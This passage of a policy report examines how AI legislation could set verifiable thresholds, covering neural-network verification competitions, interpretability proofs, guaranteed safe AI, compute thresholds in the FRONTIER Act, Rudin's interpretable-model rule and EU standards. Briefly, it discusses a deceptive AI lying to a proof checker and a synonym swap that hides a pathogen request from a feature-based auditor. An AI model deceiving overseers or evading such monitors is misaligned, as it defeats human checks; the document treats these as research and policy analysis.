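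| Image classifiers trained for robustness | Not stated | Small changes to pixels do not change the class | 27 proved, 11 refuted, of 60 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to pixels do not change the sign | 0 proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the class | 18 proved, of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard it is to prove things about a network. The largest network passed every test, partly because some of its problems altered very few pixels. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights but were much harder, although their designers had also removed the easy cases. Current language models are also transformers, so this is a bad sign for a law requiring proofs about chatbots.

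The sentence classifiers are the closest examples to a chatbot rule. Some must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human, which matters where the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence, treated each list as a point, and drew the smallest box containing all the paraphrases' points. A proof covers every point in the box, but not paraphrases that fall outside it, and it does not check the language model that produces the numbers. A counterexample can be equally hard to interpret, because the point may not correspond to any sentence.

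A robustness requirement would also need a pass mark, since hardly any classifier is robust on every image. Kaulen trained one of the image classifiers in the table to resist changes of up to 2 units in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifier labelled 85.37% of test images correctly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.28% of the test images and ran out of time on another 14.33%. The share of images on which the model is robust is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. If a statute required 65%, nobody could yet tell whether this model complied.

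### When the verifier makes a mistake

A program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or that they could not support with a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Three others gave 94, 58 and 14, and the winner gave one. SobolBox, another entrant, sometimes reports that a claim holds after a thorough search finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they are test results rather than proofs.

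False claims of proof are hard to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare answer of "proved" gives an outsider nothing to check. In one competition, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200 claims, so a program that printed "proved" every time would also have earned full marks. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

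The obvious remedy is to require the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checking proofs this way would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers. A regulator might hesitate to trust a verifier written by an AI, but would have no reason to distrust its proofs once an independent checker had confirmed them.

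Rounding can also make the product behave differently from the proof. Many verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds. If the true minimum of y were one billionth above 0, a computer could print a value just below 0 even though the proof was correct. The competition's rules now allow for such cases. A counterexample that violates the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full marks but does not overturn another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can both score. A court could not accept that, so a legal requirement should either specify the arithmetic or demand a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

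### Networks written from a specification

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, closed the rounding gap for some very small networks. A language model read a plain-language description of each task and wrote a program that set every weight, with no training. The researchers then tried to prove 15 networks correct on every input in a stated domain, using the same 32-bit arithmetic the networks run in. They succeeded for 12, usually in seconds.

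One of these networks checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid. There are 10¹⁶ such numbers, but the proof took a tenth of a second. The network adds up contributions from the digits, so the researchers only had to follow the 145 internal states it can reach instead of trying every number. Another network gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. Its first version was wrong by one day for every date because the language model had supplied the wrong value for a constant, and the check exposed the mistake.

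The researchers also state where each guarantee ends. A network that finds the shortest route through a map is exact for distances up to 4,096, but for longer ones it returns 4,096 without warning. As a simple safeguard, they suggest flagging every answer of 4,096. The guarantees also lapse if the hardware switches to less precise arithmetic. In a 16-bit format, a network that measures distances in a maze starts to go wrong at 684 steps. A useful legal certificate would likewise need to state which inputs it covers, which arithmetic it assumes, what happens outside those limits and how a user can notice.

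All the certified tasks have a complete specification, such as the published rule for card numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that an ordinary program would be simpler than a network for a rule used on its own. Developers mostly train networks for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, and for those tasks the method has no specification to compare the network with.

### How far proofs reach into language models

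A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try every one in the worst case. Proof becomes practical only if X has a structure that the verifier can exploit, as the card numbers did, and "all prompts up to a given length" does not provide one.

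Understanding the model's internals might provide the missing structure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this idea on single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every input would take almost 17 million runs. The researchers used what they knew about the mechanism to deal with many inputs at once, and proved a minimum accuracy for the model. The proof needed less computing when they understood more of the mechanism.

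*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. The verifier receives the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for performance. A faithful explanation leads to a higher guarantee and a shorter proof. This is attractive for a legal test because a bad explanation can weaken a certificate but cannot make it false. Ablation scores and probe scores lack that protection. But the 2024 work also identified the main obstacle, which is that a proof must assume the worst case for every small part of the model that the explanation leaves out. These allowances add up, and in a large model they could make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

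Two groups in Munich applied formal methods to parts of real language models in 2026. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examined sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen to features about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have let the reworded request through.

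Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the output of an SAE for GPT-2 could stray from the activations it is supposed to copy, over a whole set of variations on a sentence. Training the SAE with the proof in mind tightened the limit by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording, and changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of single-synonym swaps. The verifiers also could not handle the whole model, so the researchers worked on each layer separately, and their results do not combine into a proof about GPT-2.

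In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Earlier researchers had assigned two heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role, noticing repeated names. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that one head kept its main target under a very small disturbance of the input in all 60 test sentences, but they could guarantee this for the other head in only one sentence. This method improves on examining one input at a time.

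The disturbances, however, were smaller than any change a user could make. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even larger disturbances are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The guarantee therefore covers small changes to the numbers that represent each sentence, but doesn't extend to any other sentence. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues also estimate one source of error from samples and add a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a guarantee that depends on samples is not a proof in the strict sense. A developer could call such a model "certified" without proving anything about how it responds to a different prompt.

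### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, and a safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

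Software that controls an insulin pump could fit this scheme. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that a patient's blood sugar stays above 70 milligrams per decilitre for the next 24 hours, with a probability of at least 99.99%. The verifier would check the software's doses against the equations. If the equations left out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof would still be valid, but a patient who had been drinking might be in danger.

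A regulator would therefore have to judge whether the world model is accurate, and no proof can settle that. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn mathematically analysable world models and keep correcting them through experience. It cites methods for measuring the error in a learned model. This is still a research programme, so a statute could not yet refer to it.

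Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that many harms have no specification. To prove that a chatbot never deceives anyone, a developer would need a mathematical definition of deception. True statements can mislead and an honest mistake is not deception, so a better definition than "every statement is true" would compare what the model tells the user with what it believes. But Wasil and colleagues knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and they said attempts to define such beliefs formally were at an extremely early stage. The world model would also have to predict how people react to what they read.

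Defenders reply that a guarantee does not require a model of everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows the world model to be incomplete, as long as its level of detail suits the specification and the setting. Defenders would also avoid having to define deception by not trusting the AI. For example, under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for proofs of individual actions, a simple program would check each proof, so a deceptive AI would gain nothing by lying to it.

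Another way to avoid trusting a network is to extract what it has learned as ordinary code that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among its approaches to guaranteed safety and illustrates the method's limits with the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program for steering a rocket after discovering how to do it, but cannot write one for how they recognise their mother's face.

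The defenders' reply is convincing for insulin pumps and rockets, where the output is a number or a program and the harm is physical. It is much weaker for an assistant that talks to people, because the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. A statute that required such a guarantee for every powerful model would in practice ban general-purpose assistants.

### Precedents in computing, aviation and voting

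In 1983, the US Department of Defense made proof a requirement for its highest computer security grade. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, graded systems from class D up to class A1, "Verified Design". For A1, a developer had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system's design, and show that the two were consistent. The developer needed only an informal argument that the code matched the specification. "Verified" therefore described the design, and a verified product could still contain programming errors.

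Very few products reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first, in the mid-1980s, and a local network from Boeing and a network processor from Gemini Computers followed in the 1990s. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years developing a secure system for the class but cancelled it in 1990, before the evaluation was complete. Class A1 required stronger evidence than the class below it but no additional security functions, so customers paid a great deal for assurance they could not see. The scheme as a whole still worked because most buyers could ask for a lower class. A licensing law that accepted only proof would give them no lower grade to choose.

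Aviation regulators have a weaker requirement that they apply more widely. DO-333, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, supplements the main standard for software on aircraft. It lets a manufacturer replace some tests with formal analysis if the manufacturer can justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The manufacturer must also justify its assumptions. DO-333 discusses several families of methods without prescribing one, and it does not require the method to be complete. If an analysis is inconclusive, it earns no credit, and the manufacturer has to use another method or run the tests.

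This approach would suit small networks in narrow roles. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the verification competition with three networks that predict how long a mechanical component will last. One claim to be checked is that the prediction stays within an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17. An authority could accept those proofs under a rule like DO-333 without choosing among the seven tools, if the manufacturer could justify the soundness of the one it used.

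American voting guidelines do not require proof that the software is correct. In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. The US Election Assistance Commission made this a requirement in its 2021 guidelines, which are voluntary unless a state adopts them. The definition does not require a particular technique, but the guidelines recognise two: paper records, and cryptographic systems that let voters check their votes. A ballot scanner can have many bugs and still comply, because officials can count the paper by hand and discover that the machine was wrong.

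Software independence is precise, testable and technology-neutral, which makes it an attractive template for AI law. A similar rule could require that no error in an AI system lead to a harmful decision that nobody can detect. It would work for an AI that reads handwritten forms, since a clerk can compare its output with the form. It would be much harder to apply to a lending model, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

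## Should the threshold be a fixed number or a comparison?

A statute can set its threshold as a fixed number or as a comparison with some alternative. A fixed number is easier to check. A comparison adjusts as technology improves, but somebody has to find the alternative and decide whether it is close enough. Legislators have decades of experience with both, mostly outside AI.

### Insurance policies that must score 40

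Many American states forbid insurers to sell a policy that is too hard to read. They measure this with the Flesch reading ease test, which gives easier texts higher scores. The West Virginia Legislature's *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, which date from 1981, require life, accident and sickness policies to score at least 40 and set out the formula in words. In symbols it is:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

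A policy with 2,000 words, 100 sentences and 3,500 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word. Its score is 206.835 − 20.3 − 148.05, or about 38.5, so it fails.

The statute sets out the scoring rules in unusual detail. It defines a word, a sentence and a syllable, lets the insurer use the pronunciation with fewer syllables when two are accepted, and allows sampling in policies of more than 10,000 words. Two officials who check the same policy should therefore get nearly the same number, and an insurer can find out before filing whether its policy will pass. An officer of the insurer must sign a certificate about the score.

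However, the score measures sentence and word length, and an insurer can change those without making the policy clearer. Cutting the average sentence from 20 words to 10 adds 10.15 points. West Virginia counts any group of words that ends in a semicolon or colon as a sentence, so the insurer could put a semicolon in the middle of every sentence and score 48.6. Nine semicolons in the whole policy would raise the score to 40. The insurer may also leave medical terms and words the policy defines out of the calculation, and these are often the hardest words.

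The formula also doesn't account for meaning. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) compares "I wave my hand" with "I waive my rights". Both score 118.2, although far more readers know the word "wave" than "waive". According to the trade magazine Insurance Journal (2019), the biggest problem with readability statutes is that they don't address what the policies contain.

The choice of number is also somewhat arbitrary. NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a survey by the association of state insurance regulators, lists a minimum of 40 in many states, 45 in Connecticut and Florida, and 50 for health and car insurance in Colorado. Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no provision. If Florida and Colorado counted sentences as West Virginia does, the health policy with the extra semicolons would pass in Florida and fail in Colorado, though readers in the two states probably don't differ much.

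Some states therefore combine the number with an official's judgement. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) says the regulator may accept a lower score if that would reflect a policy's readability more accurately. New York's law, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires both a score of 45 and that the policy be written in a "clear and coherent manner". The score then serves as a quick first screen. Minimum scores for interpretability could serve the same purpose, since circuit size and probe scores are also proxies for understanding.

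### A compute threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a fixed number to decide which models it covers. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this number by regulation but not lower it. Suppose training a dangerous model takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms halve that amount every year. In two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the bill would not cover it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level best calculated to include models that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithms into account. Meeting that requirement would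 then take a lower number, which only Congress could enact. The review every two years need only determine whether an increase is warranted.

A one-way power protects small developers from a regulator who keeps extending the law, and it suits a Congress that wants to decide itself whom to regulate. But letting the regulator only narrow the law is odd when the proxy captures less of the danger as algorithms improve.

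The bill also shows how easily a precise number can go wrong in drafting. In the electronic text of the sponsors' copy, dated the day before introduction, the threshold is "10✖26", which, read literally, is 260 operations and would make every foundation model a frontier model. The symbol may come only from the way the file stores a superscript, and a court would almost certainly read the threshold as 10²⁶, the figure in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

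The cross-references contain a clearer mistake. The definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" for the amount of computing, and the power to raise the threshold refers to subsection (l) of section 2. But section 2 has no lettered subsections, only paragraphs numbered 1 to 22. The threshold is in paragraph 12, and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The other incorrect letters correspond to the right paragraphs in the same way, so somebody probably renumbered the definitions and forgot to update the references. Congress can easily fix this while the bill is in committee. If it doesn't, a developer near the threshold could try to use the mistake in court.

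### Rudin's rule

In her advice to US senators, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin proposes a comparison instead of a number. She would forbid black-box models for high-stakes decisions "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". She limits the rule to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and to uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She allows exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for results that people can easily check.

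Rudin's evidence comes from cases where a simple model matched a complicated one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, a program that uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, with a list of three rules that a computer learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

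The organisers of a 2018 competition on loan defaults, including the credit-scoring company FICO, asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, because they thought no interpretable model could be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.792 for a neural network, 0.801 for logistic regression and 0.806 for an interpretable model that adds up several small scores. The results varied by about 0.025 between test samples, so the ranking is unreliable, but the neural network had no advantage. A decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy, the same as the neural network, and took eight seconds to compute.

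Interpretable models can also help people find errors in data. When Rudin's team predicted electrical faults under New York's streets, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the simple models spotted mistakes in the records, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm had.

### Many equally good models

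Rudin and her collaborators explain these results with the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one murder. It contains every model whose error is within a chosen distance of the best:

error of model ≤ lowest error + θ

If the best model misjudges 27% of applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that misjudges no more than 28%.

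Models can be represented as points, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. For example, if the set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best one.

Noise tends to make the set of near-best models large. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no application form can predict. A complicated model fits these chance events in the training data and does worse on new applicants, so the developer has to simplify it. Among simpler models, a larger fraction perform about equally well. The argument fails when a complicated rule determines the outcome exactly, because then few models may come close to the best. In *Leo Breiman, the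 Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives this as the reason very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, where she regards the right answer as certain.

The theory suggests that a simple model is likely to exist, but it does not provide one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls proving that an interpretable model exists in a particular Rashomon set "a challenging practical problem". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large. A legislature could turn this into a presumption that an adequate simple model exists if five different methods give similar results. The developer would then have to show otherwise.

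### Newer results favour the black box

Simple models do less well in broader comparisons. *TabArena* (2025) rated methods on 51 tabular datasets using Elo scores, as in chess. RealMLP, a neural network, came first with 1569. The best version of the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, scored 1292, and linear models scored 919. On the usual Elo scale, the 277-point gap between RealMLP and the explainable boosting machine means that RealMLP would win about 83% of the time.

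However, a win can be very small. *TabArena* also reports how far each method's error was from the lowest on each dataset. On average, the lowest error was 14.4% below that of the boosting machine and 6.4% below that of RealMLP. For a simple model with an AUROC of 0.842, reducing the error by 14.4% would raise the AUROC to about 0.865. That difference is real, but it compares the simple model with whichever method was best on each dataset. The average may also obscure noisy problems on which simple models do about as well.

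The best black box keeps changing too. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a 220-million-parameter foundation model for tables whose strongest version beat RealMLP on 96% of the *TabArena* data splits only 15 months later. Conventional neural networks still did better on large datasets and on some that require predictions about later periods or unfamiliar groups. These results weaken Rudin's claim that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

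Smaller studies reach mixed conclusions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. It also cites public policy research that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The evidence as a whole supports a presumption in favour of simple models for decisions such as lending and bail, but not an assumption that they will always match the best black box. The result of a comparison will often depend on how much difference in accuracy the law tolerates.

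### When does 0.842 equal 0.850?

Suppose a lender has a black box with an AUROC of 0.850 on test applications, and its best simple model has 0.842. The standard error of the difference is 0.012, so a new sample of applicants could easily reverse the order. Whether Rudin's rule bans the black box depends on what "equally accurate" means and on who has to prove it. The table uses a 95% confidence level.

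| Legal test | Calculation | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| The simple model scores at least as high | 0.842 is below 0.850 | Allowed |
| The difference is not statistically significant | 0.008 ÷ 0.012 = 0.67, below 1.96 | Banned |
| The measured gap is at most 0.005 | 0.008 is above 0.005 | Allowed |
| The measured gap is at most 0.01 | 0.008 is below 0.01 | Banned |
| The regulator must prove that the true gap is below 0.01 | It could be as large as 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.012 = 0.028 | Allowed |
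| The developer must prove that the true gap is above 0.01 | It could be as small as 0.008 − 1.645 × 0.012 = −0.012 | Banned |

The significance test is a poor choice because its result depends on the amount of data. With this standard error, any gap below about 0.024 counts as equality. If the lender collected 16 times as many test cases, the standard error would fall to 0.003, the same gap of 0.008 would be significant, and the black box would become legal. A small lender with little data might never justify a better model.

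A stated margin avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much a gap of that size matters. A gap of 0.01 in AUROC means that, out of every 100 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the simple model ranks one more pair in the wrong order. The statute must also specify the measure, because a bank that refuses everyone above a certain risk may care more about its errors near that cut-off than about AUROC.

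The last two rows have the same data and the same margin but opposite results, because neither side can prove its case. If the true gap is 0.008, the regulator would need nearly 100 times as many test cases to show that the gap is below 0.01. With a margin of 0.03, the existing data would be enough. If a drafter chooses a narrow margin, the outcome of many cases will therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof.

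### Who looks for the alternative?

Rudin puts the burden on the organisations that produce black boxes. Under her wording, a developer who wants to keep a black box must show that no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed. Nobody can prove that by trying models one at a time, so a workable rule has to require developers to search for such a model instead.

Trying one interpretable method would not be enough. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, they found no stable ranking of methods and no reliable way to predict which would do best. Methods designed to produce very compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring how well black boxes perform, then trying to match them with recent interpretable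 algorithms, because those from the 1980s are often less accurate. A statute could require the developer to document such a search, with a minimum number of methods and a fixed computing budget.

Rudin also offers a weaker proposal, which would require a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would force the company to try those methods, and it avoids having to define "equally accurate". Buyers and regulators would decide whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability. Both proposals still require a definition of "interpretable", because without one the company could not tell which models to compare. Rudin thinks there can never be a single definition for every field.

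If the threshold is a comparison, the required standard can move in either direction after a model is approved. A legal black box may become illegal when someone publishes a more accurate interpretable model. If someone then builds a better black box, the simple model is no longer "equally accurate", and the law permits black boxes again. The statute therefore needs a date for the comparison, such as the day of approval, or a fixed period for replacing the model.

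Other areas of law have settled these questions in different ways.

**Best available technology.** Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency identifies the best technology an industry can afford and sets numerical limits based on that technology's performance. A factory can use any equipment that meets the limits, which stay fixed until the agency revises them. For lending, an agency could study interpretable models across the industry and decide once for all lenders whether a loss of 0.008 is acceptable.

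Article 8 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" suggest that one laboratory's new result does not raise the standard immediately. German law distinguishes three levels of strictness, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The "generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners already do. The "state of the art" can include better methods that few have adopted. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science, and if engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

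**As low as reasonably practicable.** British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove this. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which weighs a model's total benefits against its risks, this test applies to each further precaution separately. A lender would have to show that losing 0.008 of AUROC was grossly disproportionate to the value of a model its staff could check, which would be difficult.

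In many American states, a person who sues over a dangerous product design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and was feasible when the company sold the product. A similar rule for AI would require the person suing to find an alternative model, even though they have the least access to data. A refused loan applicant could hardly train an alternative model without the lender's records, though a court might order the lender to hand them over.

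These tests could lead to opposite results for the same lender. The British test would probably require the simple model, while the American product liability test would leave the black box in use unless an applicant could afford an expert.

### What happens with frontier models?

A fixed threshold can easily ban every frontier model. A statute might require that people who have studied a model can predict its answers with a kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing. Someone who followed the branches of the seven-endpoint loan tree could score 1, but nobody has come near 0.8 across everything a general-purpose chatbot does. If the legislature lowered the threshold until some chatbots passed, it would be certifying models that people barely understand.

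Rudin's rule has the reverse problem, because it permits the black box and requires nothing more if no interpretable model is equally capable. Rudin lists language generation among the fields that benefit from very complex models, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful. A frontier developer could satisfy the rule by pointing out that sparse language models need far more computing to reach the same ability.

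The rule still matters when someone uses a frontier model for a narrow task. If a bank pastes applicants' income and debts into a chatbot and asks for a credit decision, the alternative is an ordinary scoring model, which may be just as accurate. A statute would cover this bank if it applied the comparison to each decision, but not if it applied it to the model as a whole.

For general uses, the word "equally" is a problem because it never requires a developer to give up any capability for a better-understood model. A legislature could instead require some sacrifice, as the British test does, but it would have to say how much. A hundredfold increase in computing costs might be grossly disproportionate for a writing assistant but justified for a model that could help design a biological weapon. That judgement depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody can yet estimate well.

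Regulators could also compare frontier models and require each developer to match the best evidence that any rival had produced for a model of similar ability. At least one model would always pass, and the standard would rise as the science improved. But if the best evidence were weak, every developer could comply with weak evidence. The strictest standard in the Kalkar decision would prevent that, because regulators would have to refuse all licences until the science was good enough. A legislature that chooses between these two approaches is deciding whether frontier development should wait for interpretability research, and it should make that decision openly.

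Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines a number with a comparison. It normally treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year, whatever the precautions would cost, and as broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those limits, the employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI law could copy this structure, but without reliable probabilities, its fixed limit would have to be something an assessor can observe, such as whether the model gave usable help with a weapon during testing. The comparison would determine how well the developer must understand the models that stay within the limit.

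## Who should write the technical criteria?

Someone has to set the permitted gap in AUROC, choose the panel for a prediction test and decide how faithful an explanation must be. Whether a lender may keep its black box can depend on whether the permitted gap is 0.005 or 0.01. A legislature can settle these details itself or leave them to a government agency, a standards body or a government-licensed private verifier.

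| Author | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Exposure to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Little of its own | Slow to correct mistakes | Voters can remove members | Lobbying |
| Agency | Depends on what it can pay | Often years for a disputed rule | Must give reasons that a court can review | Lobbying, and staff who hope to work for the companies |
| Standards body | High, much of it on loan from companies | More than three years for the first EU standard on AI | Indirect, through the authority that adopts the standard | Companies' own staff help to write the text |
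| Licensed verifier | High if it can recruit | Could change a test within weeks | Can lose its licence | The developer chooses and pays it |

Insurers can still apply West Virginia's 1981 readability formula because the way to count syllables has not changed. Tests of AI models go out of date faster. The best black-box model for tabular data lost its lead within 15 months, less time than many legislatures need to pass an amendment. But some choices depend on values, such as how much accuracy a society should give up for a lending model that people can check, and elected legislators have the best claim to make them.

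An agency can revise its criteria without a new statute. In the United States, it normally has to publish a draft rule, respond to significant comments and defend its reasons if sued. This process is slow, but it leaves a public record of why the margin is 0.01 and not 0.03. The agency also has to compete with AI companies to hire people who can design such tests.

### How a European standard gets legal force

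The EU leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. Since 1985, its product laws have set "essential requirements" and harmonised standards have specified the detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, was the first AI standard to complete the whole standardisation process.

The process starts with a request from the Commission. In May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write AI standards. It replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. The new request covers the main requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14).

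A joint committee of the two associations, called JTC 21, then drafts the text. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. In early 2026, seven Commission officials were observers, who could advise the committee but not vote or write the text.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies vote on it in a public enquiry, during which anyone with an interest can comment. EN 18286 failed this vote in January 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that too few countries supported the draft and that it drew 1,288 comments. The drafters revised it, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

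A standard approved by the standards bodies has legal effect only after the Commission assesses whether it reflects the Act and cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The whole process took about three years and five months.

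A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must show that the provider broke the law. A provider may demonstrate compliance in another way, but few will want the extra risk.

The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, and an annex maps those requirements to the standard's clauses. EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality, so following it creates no presumption that a bank's staff can interpret the output of the provider's scoring model.

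The Commission's checklist for assessing standards would be useful to anyone defining "interpretable". Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A clause that repeated the Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" would fail on both counts. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. Interpretability is hard to specify this way because it depends on the reader. The standard could fix the reader in advance, for example as a panel of 20 loan officers who have had two hours with the manual, so that their score would count as a property of the product.

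### Do the drafts contain a measurable requirement?

The standard closest to the subject is prEN 18229, whose three parts cover logging, transparency and human oversight. All three parts are still European drafts, and the published previews contain no numerical test of interpretability.

Part 1, on logging, went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. The preview in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from a system's logs a "sufficient account" of how it was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The word "sufficient" brings back the problem that the standard was supposed to solve. Traceability also differs from interpretability, since a log can establish what a neural network did without explaining why. The draft does include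 some testable requirements. For instance, if harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until somebody could identify and attribute that harm.

Part 2 is the natural place for a measure of how well a deployer can interpret a system's output. The public abstract of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on transparency but does not set out any of them.

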